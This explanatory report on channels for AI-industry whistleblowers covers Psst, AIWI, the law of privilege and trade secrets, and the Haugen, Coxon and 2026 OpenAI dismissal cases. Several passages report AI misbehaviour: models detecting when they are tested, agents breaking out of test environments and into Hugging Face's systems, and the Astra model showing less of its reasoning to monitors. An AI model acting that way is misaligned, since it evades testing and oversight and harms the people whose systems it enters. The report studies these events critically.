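A match does not make the witnesses harder to identify, either. If the company knows that one of five people talked, each has a 20 percent chance of being the source, and if it learns that two did, the chance rises to 40 percent. The second witness adds corroboration, companionship, and some protection against being dismissed as a lone crank. Gibson has seen whistleblowers fare better in groups. Psst represented several former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching AI to oil producers, and she thought Microsoft could not immediately single out one of them. Being in a group gives better cover when many people could have known the facts.

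### Removing the lawyer from the lock

In the current safe, the employee has to trust Psst's lawyers not to open her deposit early. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes meant to reduce the need for that trust. Its Rendezvous Protocol encrypts a disclosure for the intended recipient, splits the encrypted text into fragments and distributes them among independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough disclosures carry the same company and issue tags, so the recipient cannot read a lone report.

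Someone still has to ensure that the servers run the right program. The lab proposes running the matching inside a secure area of a processor, where the computer's operating system cannot inspect it. The processor can prove cryptographically which program it is running, and the employee's device can check that proof before sending anything. This is closer to verifiable anonymity than a promise from Psst, but the employee would have to trust the processor's maker and hope that the server operators do not collude.

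An automatic threshold also gives the employer a new way to find out whether employees have deposited reports. A loyal employee could deposit a false report about the company and ask to hear about matches. If the lawyers contacted him, he would learn that a colleague had deposited something, though not who or what. Requiring proof of employment would not stop him, since he does work there. A lawyer who reads both entries might notice that one is vague or contrived, which is a reason to keep a human in the process.

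Proof of employment is still needed to keep out pranksters. Besides the disguised email, the lab has tried two other methods. One confirms that a user is connecting from the company's network while hiding that she is contacting Psst. The other confirms that her LinkedIn account lists a verified company email address, without collecting her name. The network check requires doing something sensitive on an employer's network, which Psst otherwise tells people never to do. The LinkedIn check avoids that and can work for former staff, so it seems more practical.

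According to Psst's *About US*, the organization has advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version of the safe from these prototypes. Gibson has also considered having a secure language model compare deposits, so that no person would read a deposit unless it matched another.

### Use and security checks

Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN, including 55 through a test version of the safe. Most people who used it wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority wanted to stay anonymous. Gibson said the system had matched at least one employee with a colleague who had similar concerns, but she could not give details. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and more use of matching.

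The figures are clearer evidence of demand for legal help than of demand for escrow. They also cover the whole technology industry and government, so the number of people from AI developers may be small. Psst's best-known client, former WhatsApp head of security Attaullah Baig, sued Meta under his own name over security flaws he alleges it ignored. Psst found him an employment lawyer who took the case at no cost to him.

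Third Opinion has no published count of the questions it receives. Neither AIWI's own account of the service nor the chapter on AIWI in its host's annual report, Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, gives one. AIWI could keep a count while still deleting conversations. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether insiders use the service, how long answers take or how often the experts confirm a concern.

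Koch expected the service to receive few questions. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious AI risks to notice them, and that perhaps dozens will ever face a critical decision about speaking up. One well-handled question a year could therefore justify the service, but such a low total could also mean that nobody trusts it.

AIWI says that outside testers regularly try to break into the GlobaLeaks software and that it is also audited. Such tests cover the software, but not necessarily AIWI's server, its calls with insiders or the habits of its staff. AIWI concedes that "100% security is never possible" and that many of the risks lie on the user's device.

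Psst's FAQ about the safe mentions no outside audit, and Psst has listed security testing among the tasks it wants volunteers for. The safe grew out of Hush Line, an open-source tip line. Micah Lee, an engineer on that project, told TIME that it met a real need but had some trade-offs in security and convenience. Because the safe runs in a browser, users have to trust the server that delivers the page. For longer conversations, they switch to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that is somewhat safer.

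### What the two organizations cannot do

Neither organization can make an AI company produce documents or answer questions. If three experts tell the employee that an unmonitored weekend test is reckless, the company may still not know that anyone has asked, because Third Opinion is not meant for reporting and AIWI would not pass the concern on without her consent. Psst's lawyers can take her evidence to a regulator with legal powers, provided one has authority over the problem.

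Both organizations are also very small. AIWI's team page lists ten people, at least three of them volunteers. Psst's team page lists two founders, one staff attorney, a community manager and a summer legal fellow. Psst also offers a year-long legal fellowship, but only to people who bring their own funding. A single complicated lawsuit could occupy most of its legal staff, so it relies on a wider network of lawyers. It was still raising money for a longer-term defense fund.

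Their dependence on donors puts these services at risk. Whistleblower-Netzwerk ran a similar project for environmental whistleblowers until its lottery funding ended in June 2025. It found no replacement funding and could not keep the project staffed as before. Losing funding would be worse for an escrow, because people leave evidence there expecting somebody to still be looking for matches years later. Companies can also put pressure on these organizations. Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

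AIWI's *Contact Hub* warns people not to describe their concern when asking for help choosing a support organization, because the conversation is not legally privileged and could come out in court. To make up for its own limits, AIWI works with other whistleblower groups. Most such groups have lawyers but no AI expertise, so AIWI offers them its experts. AIWI also argues that Third Opinion benefits developers, since an employee who learns that her worry was mistaken has no reason to leak it.

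Gibson accepts most of the criticisms of Psst but argues that the alternative is worse. In her view, it relies on a shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers, and companies now divide information so finely that few insiders see enough to justify the risk.

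## Lawyers, regulators and the press: three cases compared

Third Opinion and Psst eventually direct insiders to lawyers, because a lawyer is the one person outside the company whom an employee can usually tell everything. The lawyer then helps the employee decide whom to tell next. In 2021 Frances Haugen's lawyers took Facebook's internal research to the SEC and Congress while a newspaper published it. In 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC through a lawyer without making their names public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, addressed the public directly under his name.

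### Legal aid for whistleblowers

Many American whistleblower lawyers work for a share of what their clients win. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when its penalties exceed $1 million, so a lawyer can afford to take a strong fraud case without charging a fee up front. If a company tests a model dangerously but legally, there is no penalty and therefore no award to share. Legal-aid groups can still take such a case because they are funded mostly by donations.

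Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that represented Haugen, does not charge its clients. John Tye, a former State Department official who had raised concerns about American surveillance, founded it in 2017 with Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer. A group of this kind works out whether what a client reports amounts to a violation, which agency could act on it and which papers she can safely keep. It also writes the complaint, deals with the agency for her and can respond if her employer threatens to sue.

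Individual lawyers sometimes do the same work for free. Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories of the 2024 letter without charge, according to AIWI. He had approached Kokotajlo after Vox's story about the exit agreements and was willing to consider suing OpenAI to protect the former employees.

### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and her lawyer tell each other in confidence when she is seeking legal advice. Neither generally has to repeat it in court, and the privilege applies from the first consultation, even if the lawyer declines the case. Courts give no comparable protection to a non-profit evaluator's promise of confidentiality.

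The privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, so a whistleblower who tells her lawyer that she copied some test logs still cannot deny it under oath. A document that existed before she hired the lawyer does not become privileged when she hands it over. Courts usually do not treat a client's name as privileged, though some make an exception where the name would reveal the confidential advice. An anonymous whistleblower has a good claim to that exception but might not get it.

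Lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients' secrets. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer break this duty to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but California's version also requires a criminal act. If an employee in San Francisco described a dangerous test that broke no criminal law, her lawyer could not report it against her wishes, even if he thought it might kill people. This makes him a safer confidant than an ombudsman, who may disclose an imminent danger, but it leaves the decision to report entirely to her.

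A lawyer who can't judge the danger himself may be able to bring in someone who can. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege could extend to an accountant who helped a tax lawyer understand what a client was telling him, much as an interpreter would. On the same basis, a lawyer could hire an AI researcher to explain test logs. But courts apply the rule narrowly. The expert has to help the lawyer give legal advice, and an opinion on whether a model is safe may not count. The expert would also work for the lawyer, so he could not question the company or publish anything on his own initiative, as an independent organization might want to.

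### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, addresses the fear that a company will sue someone for handing over its secrets. An individual is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if her disclosure meets three conditions:

1. She makes it in confidence.
2. She makes it to an attorney or, "directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official.
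3. Her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An employee may also include trade secrets in a court filing if she files it under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in contracts that cover confidential information. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in AI cases. Suppose the employee in the monitoring example gives her lawyer the test plan. If the company had assured investors that it monitors every test, she can say she suspects fraud without having to prove it. If the company gave no such assurance and no rule requires monitoring, she has a danger to report but no suspected violation. She might still argue that she went to the lawyer to find out whether the company had broken the law, which is a reasonable reading of "investigate". But once the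 lawyer tells her that it had not, she can hardly rely on the immunity to send the plan to a government agency.

Non-profit evaluators are not among the permitted recipients. The word "indirectly" might cover an evaluator that only passed a confidential report to an official, but an employee would take a considerable risk by relying on that reading. The argument would be even weaker if the evaluator studied the plan for its own purposes or raised it with the company.

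The immunity is also limited to trade-secret claims. The statute does not expressly cover lawsuits for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, and it does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain evidence. The immunity also may not end a case quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus relied on the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case, because the court did not yet know what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything else.

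### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on a team that dealt with election misinformation. The company disbanded the team after the 2020 American election, and she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of which ordinary employees could open on the company's internal network. She contacted Whistleblower Aid in the spring of 2021 and left Facebook in May.

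The SEC does not regulate hate speech or teenagers' mental health. Haugen's lawyers therefore argued that Facebook had misled investors, comparing what it had told them and the public with what its own researchers had written. They filed at least eight complaints making this argument. One contrasted Facebook's assurances about removing hate speech with an internal estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3 to 5 percent of such content.

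This approach brought the documents within the SEC's jurisdiction. It also meant that Haugen was reporting a suspected violation of law, as the trade-secret immunity requires, even though she was most troubled by harm to users that might have been legal.

The Journal began publishing on 13 September 2021 without naming its source. Haugen revealed her name on the television program *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. A group of news organizations obtained redacted copies of the documents that her lawyers had given Congress, and ran their own stories from late October.

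Federal statutes forbid a public company to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud to a regulator or Congress, but they do not clearly protect employees who go to a newspaper. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against the auditors, holding that the statute they relied on protected reports to federal authorities, Congress and supervisors, but not leaks to the press.

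Facebook could therefore have tried to sue Haugen over the documents she gave the Journal, but it did not. On 30 September, one of its executives told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate. The promise did not cover her disclosures to the newspaper. A lawsuit would have confirmed that the documents were genuine and given her lawyers a chance to demand more documents. Haugen had already left her job, and she told the New York Times that cryptocurrency investments had made her financially secure. Someone who still depends on an AI company for her salary and visa is in a much weaker position.

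Press coverage produced the earliest result. On 27 September, two weeks after the first article and while Haugen was still anonymous, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were both under way before the first article. The European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft bill in May 2021. AIWI credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping both laws, and she may well have changed what they contained or made them easier to pass.

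The SEC has not publicly announced an enforcement case based on her complaints. Still, the law protected her disclosures to the agency and gave her lawyers a framework for the evidence. Facebook made some of its internal discussion groups private, so a later whistleblower would find less material openly available, and fewer colleagues could also have leaked it.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

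In July 2024, after OpenAI's exit agreements had already embarrassed the company, the Washington Post reported that insiders had complained to the SEC about its contracts. They alleged that the agreements required employees to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them waive any whistleblower award, and banned criticism of the company with no exception for reporting securities violations. They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and have it tell current and former staff about their rights.

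The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication breaks the rule.

A company can violate the rule without silencing anyone. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC did not allege that the warning had silenced anyone. Penalties have since grown, and J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements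 that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

People worried about AI went to the SEC, a securities regulator, because it had authority over the contracts that stopped them from describing the dangers they feared. No American agency had authority over most of the dangers themselves. SEC staff only had to read the contracts, not understand AI or decide whether OpenAI was reckless.

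It also made the complainants unusually hard to identify. An anonymous whistleblower who wants an SEC award has to sign the form under penalty of perjury, and her lawyer checks her identity and keeps the signed copy. The agency learns her name only later, normally before it pays her. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, by an estimate that AIWI cites, so the company could not have identified the person who supplied a standard contract from its text. If each of 500 people was equally likely to have supplied it, the company had a 0.2 percent chance of guessing right, compared with 8.3 percent for the twelve who knew about the unmonitored weekend. OpenAI could reasonably have improved its odds by suspecting its known critics first, but it had nothing as specific as a list of who attended a meeting.

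OpenAI had already given way on non-disparagement in May, within a week of Vox's first story, so the complaint could achieve little more on that issue. The company's spokeswoman replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its departure process. In July, five senators wrote to Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any remaining terms that could penalize people for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May.

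AIWI has found no public record of any action by the SEC. The agency may have closed the matter or decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, but outsiders cannot tell because the SEC does not usually comment on its investigations.

Even a complete victory would not have protected disclosures to independent organizations, because Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could comply by adding a sentence that lets employees contact the SEC and other agencies, and still forbid them to show anything confidential to a non-profit evaluator.

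### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

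Coxon disclosed opinions more than facts. His best-known line was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, reasoning that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He added that models often detect when someone is testing them. The cyber incidents he cited as evidence of danger were already public, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems.

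Coxon does not appear to have released any internal documents. Mills does not mention a confidentiality agreement, so it is unclear whether he knew of specific problems and kept quiet. He may have had no single incident to report. He objected to the direction of the whole industry, and no hotline or regulator is designed to receive that kind of complaint.

Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he lost his. Anyone who quit that early would have lost the same thing, whatever they said afterwards, whereas Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned. The loss made Coxon more credible, because he no longer gained from a rise in Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized by name. Under the exit terms that OpenAI used until May 2024, that criticism might have put his shares at risk, so the earlier dispute had probably made it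 safer for him to speak.

Some Anthropic employees responded publicly before the company commented. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years. Coxon thus found named witnesses within days, while finding them secretly through Psst's safe might take months. However, they supported his view of the risk, not an allegation about anything Anthropic had done.

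According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business had agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down. None of the coverage describes a threat or lawsuit against Coxon. Suing him would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reputation for caution and would have required the company to identify a confidential fact he had revealed.

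### The political response to Coxon

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems to a ban on superintelligence. Several lawmakers favored a special committee on AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the debate had backed the same bill.

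The people who controlled the agenda did much less. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is a drawback of going public with a general warning, because a skeptical legislator has no document to read or specific claim to check and must decide whether she trusts the speaker. At the end of September, President Trump signed an agreement under which AI companies would take voluntary safety steps.

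New York City's council moved faster. On 5 October, 27 days after his posts, Coxon testified voluntarily at a hearing for all 51 members (Stan, 2026, *More likely than not that humanity loses control*). He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This may be his most checkable claim. An investigator could sample recent changes and find out who reviewed each one, though that would be hard to do in a council hearing.

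Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness because confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires. Turner gave the more detailed account of a company's conduct. He told the council that he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures for a contract with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had already published this in an essay in July, so the subpoena does not explain why he felt able to say it.

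The council could also summon the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives. When Speaker Julie Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, none could give a figure, and OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. SpaceX's AI business did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court. A legislature has legal power over a company, but using it against one that refuses to comply can take a long time.

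Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). She also sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon would probably have earned nothing under the bill, because he did not report a violation punishable by a fine.

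### Comparing the three cases

| | Haugen, 2021 | OpenAI complaint, 2024 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tens of thousands of pages | Standard contracts | His own account |
| Main recipients | Lawyers, SEC, Congress, press | Lawyer, SEC, then Congress and press | The public, then a city council |
| Identification | Anonymous in public until she chose to appear | Names never published | Named from the start |
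| Known retaliation | No lawsuit | None reported | None reported |
| First visible response | Two weeks after the first article | Senators' letter the same month | Within days |
| Result at the company | Paused a product | Had already changed its main terms | Chief executive endorsed a slowdown |
| Result from the regulator | No announced case | No announced case | Did not use one |

The absence of known retaliation is weak evidence about the risk to someone who stays in her job. Haugen and Coxon had left before they spoke, so their companies could no longer dismiss or demote them. Fame also protected them, since millions of people would have noticed a lawsuit. Current employees are more exposed, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 illustrates. Outsiders cannot know how the people behind the SEC complaint fared.

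Publicity produced the fastest responses, and the source's anonymity did not seem to slow them down. Facebook paused its product before the public knew who the source was, because the documents were convincing on their own. Coxon had no documents, so he had to give his name and job history for anyone to listen. An insider with strong written evidence can therefore stay anonymous for longer, provided that enough colleagues had access to the same material.

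A quick response may achieve little, however. Executives who agree that AI should slow down have not committed to any specific action, and a letter from senators does not oblige a company to change a contract. The SEC could have penalized OpenAI or ordered it to notify its former staff, but it had announced neither.

Haugen's disclosure went furthest because she did not rely on one recipient. Her lawyers kept her complaints in a legally protected form, Congress gave her a public platform, and the Journal added pressure that neither could. This worked partly because a reporter could understand the documents, such as a slide on which Facebook's researchers described harm to teenage girls. None of her recipients would have been well placed to interpret logs from a test of an unreleased AI model. An independent expert body could interpret such logs, and would be most useful working for the lawyer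 before anyone files or publishes anything.

Her lawyers' method may also become more useful in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. As they tell investors more about their safety practices, insiders will more often be able to compare those statements with what they have seen. The method would still not work against a company that described its risks candidly and took them anyway.

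### Evidence from larger samples

AIWI's collection contains six named and sixteen anonymous cases, which its staff chose from more than 70. Haugen and Kokotajlo are among the six. AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. Half are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks this is an undercount.

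The six people had very different outcomes. One still works for the company where they raised their concerns, and three founded organizations. Shane Jones warned American authorities about violent and sexualized pictures from a Microsoft image generator, and Microsoft later updated some of its safety features. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. AIWI credits his reports to American regulators with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he remains unemployed.

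A success rate of six out of six should not reassure anyone very much, because people hear about the disclosures that work. Suppose only 10 in every 100 disclosures lead to change, and researchers hear about 60 percent of those but just 2 percent of the rest. They will know of 6 successes and 1.8 failures:

$$\frac{6}{6 + 1.8} \approx 0.77$$

About 77 percent of the known cases would then be successes, although the true success rate was 10 percent. Six known cases chosen at random would all be successes about one time in five. These percentages are invented, but they show how relying on well-known cases can make speaking up look far more effective than it is.

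All sixteen anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. This is almost no evidence of which recipient anonymous insiders prefer, because AIWI used only public sources and an anonymous report to a lawyer or regulator normally leaves no public trace. The cases also don't support AIWI's suggestion that anonymous reporting has overtaken named disclosure, because its staff selected both the anonymous and the named cases. Some cases involve many people. More than thirty current and former xAI workers told reporters that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material, and AIWI counts them as one case.

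The anonymous cases show that an unnamed source with good documents can get results. In August 2025 a news report revealed a 200-page internal Meta document that let the company's chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. It helped that people could object to the policy without technical training. Another case seems closer to the AI risks that the 2024 signatories had in mind. In April 2025 insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI reports no comparable official response.

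Little is known about what happened to the sixteen sources. If a company quietly identified and dismissed one of them, she would have good reason not to tell anyone, and the case would still appear in the collection as a successful anonymous disclosure.

SEC award winners are a larger and less hand-picked group, but a narrow one. The SEC counts three-quarters of the winners with inside knowledge as having first reported internally, but that includes people who only understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about the violation. Some of them may never have reported anything inside the company.

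Award winners are also rare. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC paid $255 million to 47 people. It received nearly 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two individuals. Excluding those two people's tips, there was about one award for every 230 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to anyone's chances, because an award usually comes years after the tip. Every winner had reported a violation that ended in a penalty of more than $1 million, so the data exclude anyone who reported a danger that broke no law.

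Beri and Baker's random sample of notable cases avoids some of the hand-picking, and retaliation was much more common in it than in the three cases here. Half of the whistleblowers in it first went outside the organization, which was not the usual first step in AIWI's collection. None of these samples includes people who consulted a lawyer and then decided to say nothing.

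## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers in 2026

Haugen and Coxon had left their companies before they spoke out. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang still worked on safety at OpenAI when the company dismissed them at the start of October 2026. Talking to outsiders was part of the job for at least two of them. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say they did the work it had given them. Much of the evidence that could settle the dispute, such as the messages and the rules in force that September, remains private.

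### What the three worked on

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own inquiry, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The two men also worked on whether people can follow an AI model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check it for signs of misbehavior, and a model is monitorable to the extent that such checks work. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to three of the company's oversight bodies, explains that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. Balesni was trying to get several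 companies to commit to preventing such drops. Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also made the model show less of its thinking. A public argument followed between safety researchers and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such losses of visible thinking. Two of the three dismissed researchers were its lead authors. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also took part in the argument.

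The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Documented |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | Documented |
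| 1 September | The Information describes Astra's design | Documented, but its source is unknown |
| September | OpenAI's security team asks the three to unlock their phones | Reported |
| 29 September | OpenAI signs a White House accord on AI safety | Documented |
| 1 October | News of the dismissals breaks | Documented |
| 8 October | The three publish their letter | Documented |
| 9 October | OpenAI responds on X | Documented |

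The date of the dismissals is slightly less certain. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, and Koch places them two days after the accord, which is the same date. Forlini dates only the first news report to 1 October. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) also covered the story that day. A week later both sides wrote that the dismissals had happened "last week", which leaves 28 September to 1 October. The best estimate is therefore 1 October, though the dismissals could have happened up to three days earlier. Some articles from 9 October cover the company's response to the letter, although their headlines could suggest that OpenAI dismissed the three then.

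### OpenAI's account

On 1 October OpenAI told the press that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work requires. On 9 October it wrote in a post, quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), that a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated "clear policies". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations.

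OpenAI denies punishing anyone for dissent and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. None of these statements specifies what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke.

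According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its internal model designs to Greenblatt, partly through disappearing Signal messages. If they did, the company's case would be much stronger than its public statements suggest, because an employee can usually explain that a model is hard to monitor without explaining how to build it.

### The researchers' account

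Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information and say they do not know who did. They say they had no reason to, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. This argument is plausible but not decisive, since someone alarmed by Astra might also have wanted the public to know about it.

Each of the three also gave a separate explanation.

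Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, never in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. In their letter, the three defend his conduct more cautiously, writing that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

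Balesni, quoted by Koch, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". By his account, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, he consulted his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case seems to have little to do with evaluators. She said OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

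If that is accurate, dismissing her for it was a mistake even from a security standpoint. The reasoning behind the FAA's waiver for pilots applies here, since an OpenAI employee who opens the wrong message now has a reason not to report it. However, OpenAI has not published its account, and its mention of a pattern implies that it had other complaints.

Korbak's and Balesni's explanations support each other, but both rest on what they remember managers telling them. They may also contradict OpenAI less than they seem to. A manager who objected to the use of self-deleting messages, or to a particular document, could have described the problem as "the way you communicated". The company could then truthfully claim that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns, even if its staff reasonably concluded that contact with outside safety groups was dangerous.

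OpenAI and the three researchers disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, and the researchers say the company was writing some of them during the investigation. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by releasing the policies with their dates, which would not require it to reveal anything about Astra.

The three researchers' denial also differs between sources. In their letter, they say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. According to a later account, they said they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, the second claim is hard to reconcile with Korbak's role, because METR could hardly have investigated a break-in without receiving confidential information from OpenAI. The first claim is narrower and easier to defend, but it does not specify what their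 jobs allowed.

The three mention one more allegation, a rumor about the sharing of a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Then too, the public could not compare the document with the accusation.

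### Unlocked phones and vanished messages

In September, OpenAI's security team reportedly called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats. Free Press Journal writes that "some of them" had been messaging an outside researcher, while another report suggests that all three had been. Neither report explains how much choice the researchers had. An employee can refuse such a request, but in a leak investigation refusing may look like an admission and may cost her the job.

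Signal encrypts messages so that someone who intercepts them, such as an employer that runs the office network, can't read them, but this doesn't protect against someone holding an unlocked phone. Disappearing messages are deleted from both phones after a set time, but the contact's name and the disappearing-message setting usually remain. OpenAI could therefore have learned that an employee was talking to Greenblatt without learning what they had discussed.

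The missing messages hurt both sides. The company cannot show what the employee disclosed, and she cannot show that it was harmless.

How suspicious is the setting by itself? Suppose 200 people at a company know about a secret design and one of them has leaked it. The leaker has a 90 percent chance of having a self-deleting chat with an outside researcher, and each innocent colleague has a 20 percent chance. If the company inspected all 200 phones, it could expect to find such a chat on about 41 of them, and the chance that any given one belonged to the leaker would be about 2 percent:

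$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 199 \times 0.2} \approx 0.02$$

If the company had good reason to believe that the leaker was one of the ten people studying how the design affected monitoring, the chance would rise to one in three:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI may have had other evidence. But in this example, most of the suspicion comes from the list of people the company starts with. Safety researchers who study a model's weaknesses will be on that list almost by definition, and they are also the most likely to know outside experts.

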